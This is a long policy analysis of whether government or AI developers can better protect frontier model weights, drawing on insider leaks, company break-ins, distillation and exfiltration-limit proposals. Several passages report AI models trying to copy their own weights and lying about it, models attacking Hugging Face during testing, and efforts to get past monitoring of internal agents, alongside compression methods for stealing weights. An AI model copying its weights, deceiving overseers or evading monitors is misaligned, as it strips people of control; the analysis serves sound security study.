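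Teixeira doesn't fit this pattern, since he seems to have had no grudge against the Air Force. The pattern also misses some of the most damaging spies. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier cases including Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who sold secrets to Moscow, and Ana Montes, a Pentagon analyst who worked for Cuba. Hanssen hid his spying for two decades. A leaker who goes to the press or posts documents online will eventually be noticed, but a spy has good reason to stay quiet and keep a clean record.

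Another weakness of studies of known insiders is that they start with people who did harm and look back for signs, and seldom count the employees who quarrelled with a manager and then did nothing wrong. If an agency screened a million cleared people, ten of them leakers, with a test that catches nine in ten leakers and wrongly flags one innocent person in a hundred, it would flag nine leakers and about 10,000 innocent people. Investigators would have to clear more than a thousand innocent people for each leaker they found, and supervisors would learn that most warnings are false. In most cases, the members of Teixeira's unit who worried about overreaction would have been right.

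False flags are much less of a problem in a small group. If only 30 people could reach a set of weights, the same test would usually flag nobody by mistake, and investigators could look closely at all 30, flagged or not. This strongly supports the experts in RAND's study who wanted access cut to the low tens, and it applies equally to an agency and a company.

### What carries over to weights

Teixeira's method would not work on model weights. An analyst has to read a document to use it and can then repeat what it says, but a person can use a model without ever seeing its weights. The weights are also too large to memorise or photograph. A two-terabyte model printed at 3,000 characters per page would fill more than 600 million pages.

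Need-to-know limits are therefore much easier to enforce for weights than for intelligence reports. After the attacks of September 2001, the intelligence agencies came under pressure to share more, and the NSA mentioned the shift from "need to know" to "need to share" in its reply to the auditors. But people can use a model without having a copy of its weights. Pistillo and colleagues note that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, has reached more than 1.3 million users, none of whom needs a copy. Sella Nevo, the RAND researcher, told AI Frontiers that most work inside AI companies wouldn't require direct read access to a frontier model's full weights either.

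Snowden helped run the machines, and his case suggests that the main danger among such insiders is an administrator whose normal work looks like theft. At a site that loads a model once and then leaves it alone, an alarm triggered by a large transfer off the servers would have few innocent explanations. If an agency installed new versions every few months, as the Pentagon's suppliers would like, its administrators would routinely move terabytes, and a thief could say, as Snowden could, that he was doing his job.

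The simple controls the House committee listed would work for weights too, probably better than for documents. Nobody at a site holding weights should need a USB port on an ordinary workstation. Snowden's use of borrowed credentials suggests a weakness in the two-person rule, though, which fails if a colleague approves a request without looking or shares a login as a favour. Hardware limits on how fast data can leave don't depend on anyone's judgement.

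Research know-how, unlike weights, is as easy to leak as the intelligence reports Teixeira shared on Discord. An agency that held only the weights would have little know-how to protect, while a national project that also did the research would have all of it, spread among hundreds or thousands of staff.

Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argue that a model with access to classified networks can do the same harm as a cleared employee. In experiments, models have tried to copy their own weights elsewhere and have lied about what they had done. The tests were contrived, and Pistillo and colleagues say that models may not behave this way in real use. If an agency let an AI agent administer the servers holding the agent's own weights, the agent would have much the same job that Snowden had in Hawaii. Most federal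 insider rules define an insider as a person, so the rules written in response to Manning and Snowden might not require anyone to watch the agent.

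## How well AI developers have kept their own secrets

The government's security failures count against government custody of AI weights only if AI companies would do better. The companies have also dealt with hackers, a convicted thief and an alleged eavesdropper. As of late November 2026, no theft of a leading closed model's weights was publicly known (a closed model is one whose developer doesn't publish its weights). The known losses at the leading American developers are of research secrets, such as code and technical plans, and of control over who uses their models.

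These losses do different amounts of damage. Anyone who steals weights has the finished model for good. Someone who steals research secrets still has to pay for training, although the secrets may make it cheaper. Someone who uses a model without permission loses access once the developer notices and cuts them off.

### Weights that leaked from other people's hands

In February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link on the web forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta had reported that a version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model from 2020, on most tests, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. Meta replied that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and defended its policy of sharing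 models with researchers. That July it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

Meta had given copies of LLaMA to many outsiders before it leaked, and one of them probably passed a copy on, so the leak is weak evidence about how well Meta guards its own servers. The French developer Mistral lost a model in a similar way in January 2024, when an employee of an early customer leaked a compressed copy of one of its older models. A developer that gave a government agency a copy of a frontier model would also be sharing its weights with an outsider.

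### Insiders at Google and OpenAI

The best-documented theft from a leading developer is the one by Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019 to work on its data centres. His indictment, described in HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*, alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors said he pasted the contents into the notes application on his work laptop, then saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. Less than a month after the uploads began, a Chinese company recruited him as its chief technology officer, and he later worked for it from China for several months. According to the indictment, he was in China again in December 2023 while a colleague scanned his badge at a Google entrance, making it seem that he was in the office.

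Google noticed the theft that same month, when Ding moved another batch of files to a personal account. Less than a week after the company asked him about it, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and he resigned soon afterwards. The FBI arrested him in California in March 2024. His main run of uploads had lasted more than eleven months, about as long as Snowden's copying, and he too started from the access his job gave him. But Google found Ding through its own records, while the NSA learned of Snowden's theft at about the time newspapers reported it.

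The research secrets Ding took described the hardware and software Google uses to train and run its models, and nobody has said they included weights. A Google spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With AI Tech Theft for Chinese Firms* (2024) that Ding had acted alone and that the company had strict safeguards and had quickly gone to the authorities. The Justice Department had not alleged at that point that he gave the files to either of the two Chinese companies he was involved with.

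In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information. A Reuters report carried by NDTV says he did it on behalf of China. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* article, says he gave the material to China, which goes further than the original charges.

The OpenAI case has not come to trial. During a security sweep on 30 September 2026, the company found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, put it there about two days earlier. According to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, the room had no camera, so the company added one, which filmed him checking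 behind the television. Security staff found a second recorder in a bag with his wallet and identification. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

Alfozan is charged with using a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that prosecutors hadn't charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. The complaint doesn't say what Alfozan meant to do with any recordings. Reuters reports that a member of the Saudi royal family he was often in touch with had tried to hire him for a new AI business in Saudi Arabia. Reuters also cites a court filing that says he used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

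OpenAI said it had no indication at that time that the employee had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. A microphone couldn't have captured weights, but executives discussed research and future products in that room. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* reports that security staff couldn't read the recorder's encrypted storage, so they had no direct way to tell what it had picked up.

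Finding the recorder within about two days was good security work, and much faster than OPM or the CIA detected their breaches. But footage showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it, and there is no sign that anyone questioned him before the sweep. He had also allegedly used a staff productivity tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars. If a company gives every employee an AI assistant with access to its internal documents, a spy on its staff can use it too.

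### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI employees had worried for years that research secrets might be stolen. In early 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed new technology. OpenAI told its staff that April, but not the public. It didn't tell the FBI because executives thought the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The *New York Times* reported the breach in July 2024.

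Reuters says that a hacker took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI. OpenAI replied that the hacker reached only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. This is only partly reassuring, because it implies that every employee could read whatever the hacker took.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote a memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after the intrusion. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He says the memo was part of the reason, which the company denies.

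Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters in November 2026 that he was far from the only one to raise concerns. Some employees had done so before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and others later went to the company's leaders and board. Several came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about their concerns.

Much of their complaint was about OpenAI's "monorepo", a single store that held most of its code. Anyone with access could read technical details of projects they had no need to know about. Reuters suggests that the monorepo's density may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material.

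Three of Reuters' sources added that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its sandboxes, the closed environments in which researchers stress-test new models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during internal testing in July 2026. Nobody stole anything from OpenAI in that incident, but it is relevant to theft because a thief breaking in would have to get through some of the same barriers that keep a model inside a test environment.

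OpenAI told Reuters that it is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, that the monorepo doesn't contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. The five sources are anonymous, so their account is hard to assess. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, has made a similar complaint under his own name, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. Aschenbrenner thinks only the government can relieve this competitive pressure.

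### Break-ins by security researchers

Two groups of outside researchers got into OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 to show that they could. Both companies reward outsiders who find and report flaws.

| | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, disclosed October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who got in | Three researchers from Hacktron AI, a small security company | Cathedral, a security company a few months old |
| Way in | A flaw in the outside software that runs OpenAI's public discussion forum | Flaws in outside software for sales and administration |
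| Use of AI | Anthropic's Claude wrote the attack code | AI agents found a route after people had tried for several days |
| Time taken | Under 72 hours | Under 12 hours for the agents |
| What they could reach | Employees' ChatGPT accounts and, through them, the monorepo | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models |
| The company on weights | The monorepo doesn't hold them | The intruders didn't reach them |

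Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI*, also from the *Wall Street Journal*, describes the first attack. On 23 July Hacktron found that the forum software mishandled certain image files. It tried to turn the flaw into an attack with a version of Claude Opus 4.8 reserved for security professionals, but failed. That evening Anthropic released Opus 5, which had produced a working attack by the next day. The attack exposed forum users' login tokens, strings of characters that prove someone has already signed in. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. One employee's account on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had access to the monorepo.

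As proof, Hacktron proposed a harmless edit to a documentation file, then stopped. Plumb (2026) says in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that the researchers stopped before reading the source code, but OpenAI found "limited reads" of code changes and of information about private code repositories. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the *Journal* that the monorepo holds the techniques that make its models faster and more efficient. A real thief would therefore have been one step from some of the company's most valuable research secrets through an unrelated public forum. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaw on its side and cancelled the affected tokens. The forum's supplier fixed its own flaw the day it heard about it.

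Anthropic and Cathedral give different accounts of the October break-in. The *Washington Post* first reported it, and the business magazine Inc. Russia summarises both sides. Anthropic says Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, personnel and computer-support systems that held some customers' and partners' contact details. It says it detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, shut off access the same day, and has seen no sign that anyone else used the flaws. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the reward programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

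Cathedral has reasons to make the break-in sound serious. Former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded it, and it sells cybersecurity to federal agencies. Alex Stamos, the security chief at another AI company, Cognition, reviewed the findings and has less obvious reason to exaggerate. According to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), he thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes an unnamed senior administration official as saying that if a company this new could get in, "potentially the Chinese aren't far behind".

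Infobae argues that each AI developer is in effect two companies, one that builds models under tight security and one that handles payroll and messaging with ordinary business software. It says that the intruders all got in through the business side and failed to break into the model-building side. It is right about how they got in, and the Treasury and other agencies were similarly breached through their suppliers. But the claim that the model-building side kept them out goes further than the evidence. Hacktron stopped on purpose and Cathedral says that it limited itself, so neither is known to have tried to break into that side.

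Even so, the ease of both break-ins is a reason to worry about leaving weights with the companies. Hacktron spent under $3,000 on AI use, according to Infobae, and a state intelligence service of the kind RAND's upper security levels are meant to stop could spend many thousands of times as much. A foreign intelligence service that read Anthropic's Slack would also learn who works with the weights and what worries them.

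### Using a model without having its weights

Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to selected organisations, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. People outside that group reportedly used it. They would have done so through Anthropic's service, as permitted users did, so Anthropic could shut them out. Someone with a strong hacking model may still do serious harm in a few days, and one careless organisation with access can be enough to let outsiders in.

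Unauthorised use can also give a rival part of what it would get from the weights. In distillation, a developer asks another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA said that six Chinese AI companies had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The resulting model is usually weaker than the original, but the original's developer can't cut off access to it.

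Government custody of the weights would not prevent distillation as long as the public could still use the model. The service itself has to guard against it by checking who its customers are and what they ask. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that looks for misuse automatically without keeping business customers' data, but a tool built to catch misuse in general may miss a customer whose questions all look innocent.

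### What the companies have done, and who has checked

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat protection for unreleased weights. The promise was voluntary and did not provide for inspections.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. Anthropic designed these controls mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and said the standard did not cover the most sophisticated state attackers.

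OpenAI's largest known security effort followed the two incidents of July 2026. In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that they had put their other projects on hold, found "a number of serious issues" and fixed them. He deserves some credit for saying so in public. But the problems had presumably been there before the engineers looked, and OpenAI staff say they had been asking the company to look for years. After Reuters asked about those complaints, OpenAI announced that it was planning another round of security work.

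The companies have also begun to train their staff against spies. OpenAI has told employees to wipe whiteboards in case cleaners are spies, and to be wary of strangers who offer romance. In one training scenario, a spy brings a child to a playground to befriend an employee. Staff at Anthropic and Google have had similar warnings, according to the *Journal* article in Mint.

Some of the people now running these defences used to work for the government. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November, up from 14 in the whole of 2025 and nine in 2024, and that former intelligence officers can earn $500,000. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has been recruiting from the CIA. Companies can evidently hire a good deal of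 the expertise that supporters of government custody often treat as exclusive to the state, though they can't gain the legal power to tap a suspect's phone this way. The hiring figures also don't show how many spies the companies have caught.

Outsiders have checked very little of how well AI developers protect their secrets. OpenAI audited itself and has published nothing like the yearly list of failures that OPM's inspector general made public. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has tried to get past OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and the newsletter thezvi notes that work remains to be done there. Hacktron and Cathedral ran the hardest public tests of how easily an outsider can get in, and both companies they tested failed. The newsletter says that most of the important hacks so far have come from people like these, who report what they find, and expects that luck to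 run out.

People who have worked at the companies are mostly pessimistic. In *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Shows How Easily America's AI Secrets Could Slip Out*, Nelson relays several of their views from the news site Vox. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks China will get whatever it wants. David Robinson, who worked on transparency in OpenAI's safety team until September 2026, gives three reasons for concern. He says that competition discourages careful work, that security has sometimes carried less prestige than research into making models behave as intended, and that capable AI agents can be hard to contain, even for their makers.

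Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, said in a public lecture in Toronto that "we are not able to adequately secure AI developments". Hayes, in *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Exposes Leaks in America's Prized AI Secrets*, notes that Christiano had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, so he now shares responsibility for one of the developers he was describing. Neither Christiano nor Hayes claims to know of a theft of weights.

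AI companies are partly justified in keeping their security details secret, since a published list of weaknesses would help a thief, but this also makes their assurances hard to test. Hayes reports that Anthropic heavily redacted an independent report on its AI progress, citing concerns about China. The public therefore can't tell how much of the missing text would have helped a foreign spy and how much would have embarrassed the company.

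## What known breaches can and cannot show about weights

Federal agencies keep even more of their security secret than Anthropic does, which makes agencies and companies hard to compare. Critics who cite past federal breaches as evidence against government custody of weights have to assume that the known breaches are a fair sample of how agencies perform, that companies would have done better against the same attackers, and that guarding weights is much like guarding what the agencies lost.

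### How the known cases came to light

Four of the five breaches became public because somebody published the material. The Shadow Brokers posted the NSA's tools, WikiLeaks posted the CIA's, newspapers reported Snowden's documents, and Discord users spread Teixeira's photographs. OPM was the only case in which defenders found a thief who was trying to stay hidden, and that breach was on an unclassified network.

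The five therefore include no established case of a foreign intelligence service quietly copying files from a classified network, which is what a theft of government-held weights would probably look like. Either this rarely happens or the victims rarely find out. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed favoured the second explanation, saying that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that counting only detected operations underestimates how often such attacks happen and how feasible they are.

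Successful secrecy is just as hard to see. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and used it to read the messages of dozens of countries for decades. The CIA kept this very valuable secret for about half a century, until the full story came out in 2020. The governments whose messages were read weren't sure it was happening. While the operation was running, a public list of security successes and failures could not have included either the CIA's success or those governments' losses.

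Lists of breaches have the same selection effect. Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, collect "notable failures", including the Manhattan Project and the theft of data from the chip designer Nvidia, to show how hard it is to secure an AI system. Such a list is a good guide to how attackers get in, but it can't show how often defences hold because it includes only failures.

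Companies also miss intrusions, and they can keep quiet about the ones they find, as OpenAI did in 2023. Federal failures tend to be better documented, through congressional inquiries, court cases and inspectors' audits, so part of the difference between the public records of government and company breaches comes from disclosure.

### How much five breaches should change anyone's mind

Breaches are evidence for leaving weights with companies only if they would be more likely when agencies guard secrets worse than companies do. Suppose the chance of at least five serious public breaches in about a decade is 95 percent if agencies are worse. It might still be 85 percent if agencies are better, because the government has so many secrets and so many people would like to expose them. After seeing that many breaches, someone who had thought it 50 percent likely that agencies are worse should move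 to about 53 percent. The 95 and 85 percent figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever both are high.

The five breaches are much stronger evidence against the idea that government custody would be perfect, since a single breach would refute it. But few people hold that view, and the security expert Aschenbrenner cites hoped only to reduce the chance of theft below 10%.

Turning the breaches into a rate doesn't help much either. If agencies had 2,000 programmes worth protecting from 2013 to 2023, five breaches would be one for every 4,400 programme-years. Five leading AI developers over four years make 20 developer-years, with no publicly known theft of a leading closed model's weights. That record rules out little, because even if each developer had a 10 percent chance every year of a theft that became public, there would be about a one in eight chance of seeing none in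 20 developer-years.

Comparing these two rates would make the government's security look better than it is. Foreign intelligence services want a frontier model more than anything most protected programmes hold. There is also no public count of those programmes, and the five breaches are only the best known. Harold Martin and Nghia Pho each took NSA secrets home for years, but neither is counted among the five unless one of them was the Shadow Brokers' source.

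Cases in which one attacker targeted both government and companies are more useful. According to RAND, the SolarWinds operation affected Microsoft, Intel and Cisco as well as the Pentagon and CISA. William Barr blamed the same Chinese effort for the thefts from OPM and several large companies. These few cases suggest that against a capable state, widely used commercial software mattered more than who ran the network. But they all involve networks connected to the internet, and proposals for government custody usually don't.

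The record of known breaches is some evidence that classified custody would at least keep out less capable thieves. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish describes how Lapsus$, a loose group he half-jokingly calls teenagers, stole information about Nvidia's chips, the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees, and source code from Microsoft. The group talked or tricked its way in, without advanced hacking tools. There is no well-known case of outsiders like these getting into an American classified network.

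### Which breach looks most like a weight store

| Breach | Agency | Classification | People with access | Attacker | Route out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel records | OPM | Unclassified | No public count; included outside contractors | Hackers linked to China | Over the internet, after a login with a contractor's password |
| Shadow Brokers | NSA | Classified | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
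| Vault 7 | CIA | Classified, mostly without compartments | Hundreds, according to Schulte | Employee with administrator privileges | Copied from backups inside the building |
| Snowden | NSA | Up to Top Secret | No public count; some files were on a network that all intelligence agencies share | Contract administrator | Removable media |
| Discord | Air National Guard | Up to Top Secret | No public count; same shared network | Network technician | Typed passages, then photographs of printed pages |

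RAND's recommendations for SL3, the security level meant to stop insiders, give an idea of what a small, closed store would look like. Under them, at most 100 people could run their own code on the weights, and only through a connection that limits how much data comes out. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could copy them. If each cleared person has about the same small chance of stealing the weights, a store that 20 people can copy carries about a fiftieth of the insider risk of one open to 1,000. The real reduction would probably be smaller, since a foreign intelligence service would concentrate on those 20.

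None of the five breaches involved a system this closed. OPM is the poorest match, since its data was on an unclassified network that contractors could reach from outside. The Discord leak is nearly as poor a match, because Teixeira took information he could read and retype. Snowden's case is closer to the theft of weights, since he was an administrator who copied digital files in bulk, but he took them from networks built for sharing.

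Vault 7 is the breach most like a theft of AI weights, since a specialised team kept usable digital tools on its own network. The CIA ran that network loosely, so the case is a good precedent for an agency that treats a model as a working tool for a large technical staff, but a weak one for a site with 20 carefully watched people. The part of the CIA's system most like such a site was the Gold folder, which WikiLeaks probably never got.

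RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a much stricter design, in which small SL5 facilities run trained models behind data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. The design keeps the software fixed and tightly restricts connections and physical access. RAND says that someone could build such a site today with proven technology, although in 2024 it had judged that SL5 was not yet possible. It recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions make them impractical for most other uses. Known breaches are very weak evidence about a facility of this kind. This gives supporters of government custody limited help, because such facilities have no record of success either.

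### Nuclear secrets as a precedent

Nuclear weapons are the obvious comparison for secrets of similar value held at a closed site. Wartime Los Alamos was a fenced laboratory on a remote plateau, where the Army censored the mail and the University of California managed the work under contract. The Soviet Union had been receiving reports on the bomb for years by the time Harry Truman learned the details, after he became president in April 1945.

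At least four Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who arrived with the British team, described the plutonium bomb to his Soviet contact before its first test, and the bomb the Soviet Union exploded in August 1949 was a close copy. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two. The fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, became publicly known only in 2019, more than 70 years after he worked there, so a list of breaches drawn up in 2018 would have left him out.

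The later record is better, though not clean. In 1999 US intelligence agencies assessed that China had obtained at least basic design information on several modern US warheads through espionage, but they didn't know whether it had obtained blueprints. The public record shows no theft of a complete modern warhead design, even though the United States built tens of thousands of weapons and employed generations of designers during this period. It also shows no theft of an American warhead. The lack of known warhead thefts is more convincing, because an inventory would reveal a missing warhead but not a copied file.

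Critics of government custody can fairly say that the government failed to keep its most valuable wartime secret, the atomic bomb, from the Soviet Union, the state trying hardest to get it. Supporters can answer that it kept the secret from Germany and Japan, and that no company has held anything comparable on its own. The bomb is also a loose comparison for weights. Fuchs could carry the essentials of a bomb design in his head, so his spying resembles a leak of research know-how more than a theft of weights. The Soviet Union also still had to build reactors to make plutonium, and obstacles like that, along with secrecy about design, are part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. A state that stole weights would need only computers, many of which it would already have.

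### How large a theft would have to be

The CIA put Schulte's theft at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes. The low estimate is less than a tenth of that, and the high estimate is 17 times as much. One account of his trial mentions a transfer of about a terabyte, which would be half the size of the model.

On the low estimate, the largest known theft from the CIA was too small to include this model. But that estimate reflects what Schulte wanted and could reach, not the most he could have carried, since the network had no effective controls on removable media. Large size may still offer some protection, as the CIA team believed that the Gold folder's size had helped to protect it.

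A thief may not need all two terabytes. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with half a byte per parameter, and that in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. It advises defenders to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the file size, which here would be 200 gigabytes, barely more than the CIA's low estimate.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can accept much heavier compression than a company running the model would, because the thief can repair the damage later with some extra training. They compressed a model 16-fold with a 1.6 percent loss of accuracy on a standard knowledge test. They think up to 100-fold compression is achievable and could cut the time for a covert theft over a network from months to days. The model they compressed was more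 than 600 times smaller than the one in this example, so their figures for frontier models are extrapolations.

Compression matters most for limits on outgoing data. RAND gives two examples of such limits, 1 percent and 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a two-terabyte model, these come to 20 and 100 gigabytes.

| What the thief sends | Size | Copies in the CIA's low estimate | Time at 5 percent a year | Time at 1 percent a year |
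|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 terabytes | Less than a tenth | 20 years | 100 years |
| Half a byte per parameter | 500 gigabytes | About a third | 5 years | 25 years |
| Compressed 16 times | 125 gigabytes | One | 15 months | About 6 years |
| Compressed 100 times | 20 gigabytes | Nine | About 10 weeks | 1 year |

These are the shortest possible times, because they assume that the thief controls every byte that leaves. A real thief would have to hide the weights among ordinary answers to users and would risk discovery every day. Still, a limit that appears to leave a 20-fold safety margin could fail within months if the most pessimistic compression estimate were right. Defenders can base the limit on the effective size instead. Five percent of 200 gigabytes is 10 gigabytes a year, so the most heavily compressed copy would take two years to get out.

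A limit that low leaves little room for legitimate users, and RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether it was practical. Some thought limits on output were extremely useful and cost little, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to ordinary use. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal from an AI safety nonprofit, suggests compressing the model's answers to reduce the number of bytes sent out. Its author, who says he isn't a security expert, estimated about a 25 percent chance that such limits could cheaply stop any theft short of a physical one, and a 60 percent chance that they would be a useful extra defence. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes that the most capable models send only very short answers to a weaker model, which writes the full text for the user.

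In May 2025, Anthropic described its own limits on outgoing data as preliminary and said it expected them to become tight enough, over time, to make undetected theft very difficult. A government site serving a few hundred analysts would send out far less text than a public service, so it could set a much lower limit without its users noticing.

Limiting network traffic doesn't stop people from carrying material out of the building, as Schulte, Snowden and Teixeira did. Of the five breaches, only OPM's certainly happened over a network. The Redwood proposal acknowledges this gap and suggests a data centre with a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves. The CIA and the NSA already had guards and secure buildings, so the searches would have to be much better than the ones Schulte and Snowden got past.

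### How much the old cases say about 2026

The thefts in these five cases took place between 2012 and 2023. Evidence about specific technical gaps goes out of date faster than evidence about habits. OPM has fixed its logins since the breach, but its logging was still poor in 2025. The most detailed public evidence on the NSA and the CIA dates from 2016 and 2017, and the agencies may have improved a great deal since then or hardly at all.

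Recent thefts may also be missing from the public record because nobody has found them yet. Buckeye's use of NSA tools went unreported for three years, and with the same delay a theft from 2025 would come to light in 2028. The lack of a known loss from a classified network since Teixeira's leak is therefore weak evidence of better security. The possibility of such a delay also weakens the AI companies' clean record as evidence that their weights are secure.

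Attackers have changed as well. Ladish said in early 2024 that ordinary computers had become much harder to break into since 2000, but that the best state hackers had kept up by spending heavily on flaws that software makers hadn't yet found. A new flaw could cost millions of dollars, and each use risked exposing it. AI may have made such flaws much cheaper, as Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI suggests. If so, a state can afford to attack more targets, and the record of breaches from 2012 to 2023 understates the danger to any agency or company network that outsiders can reach, though defenders can use the same AI tools to find flaws first.

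The evidence about insiders is the least outdated. Fuchs in 1945 and Teixeira in 2022 were both trusted people with access to secrets and a way to pass them on, and better software has not removed that problem. The lessons about administrators from Snowden and Schulte probably still apply to any site that people have to maintain.

The developers' record has a different weakness. For most of the period it covers, their models were less worth stealing. A state that saw little military value in a chatbot in 2021 would have had no reason to mount a top-priority operation against its developer. A developer that no capable state had seriously tried to rob would have the same clean record as one that had stopped every attempt. The government's record with weights is even shorter. Nobody has reported the loss of the o3 copy that is probably at Los Alamos, but that copy was also a less tempting target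 than an unreleased model.

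## Moving the weights, copying them or leaving them: how the arrangement changes the risk

OpenAI kept the o3 weights when it put a copy on the Los Alamos supercomputer, so anyone who wanted to steal the model had two places to try. If the laboratory had received the only copy, a thief would have had one. Nobody knows how secure either place is, but the chance that at least one of them is breached can't be lower than the chance that the laboratory is.

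### The chance of losing at least one copy

Let d be the chance that someone steals the developer's copy within a given period, such as a year, and let g be the same chance for the government's copy. If the developer hands over the weights and keeps no copy, the chance of theft goes from d to g, so moving the weights lowers the risk if g is smaller than d.

If the developer keeps its weights and an agency gets a second copy, a thief needs to succeed only once. The developer's copy gets through the year safely with probability 1 − d, and the government's with probability 1 − g. Suppose the two risks are independent, meaning that the theft of one copy makes the theft of the other neither more nor less likely. Then both copies stay safe with probability (1 − d)(1 − g), and the chance that a thief gets the weights from somewhere is

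1 − (1 − d)(1 − g).

This equals d + g(1 − d). The second term can't be negative, so adding a copy never brings the risk below d, however well the agency guards it.

Suppose d = 0.20 and g = 0.05. These numbers are invented, and they favour the government by making the risk at its site a quarter of the risk at the developer's. Moving the weights to the government site cuts the risk from 0.20 to 0.05, but adding a copy there raises it to 0.24.

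An agency that receives a copy might help the developer in return, for example by warning it about attackers. The total risk then falls below the original d only if this help pushes the developer's own risk below (d − g)/(1 − g). In the example this is 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16, so the help has to cut the developer's risk by about a fifth to offset the new copy. If g is at least as large as d, no amount of help is enough.

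The agency could also give the same help without taking a copy, which is always safer. The table shows the example for two values of g, assuming the help halves the developer's risk.

| Arrangement | Risk if g = 0.05 | Risk if g = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the weights, no help | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Weights moved to the government | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Copy added, no help | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Copy added, help cuts d to 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.19 |
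| Developer keeps the weights, help cuts d to 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Preventing theft is therefore a bad reason for an agency to want a second copy. The agency may have good reasons besides that, such as running the model on secret data, but it would then have to accept the extra risk.

### Where the formula is too simple

The risks to the two copies probably aren't independent. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* describes OpenAI and Microsoft jointly deploying the model at Los Alamos, so a flaw in either company's software could expose both copies. The company and the government also draw on some of the same people. Constantin reports that Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board and that a former FBI agent runs its corporate security.

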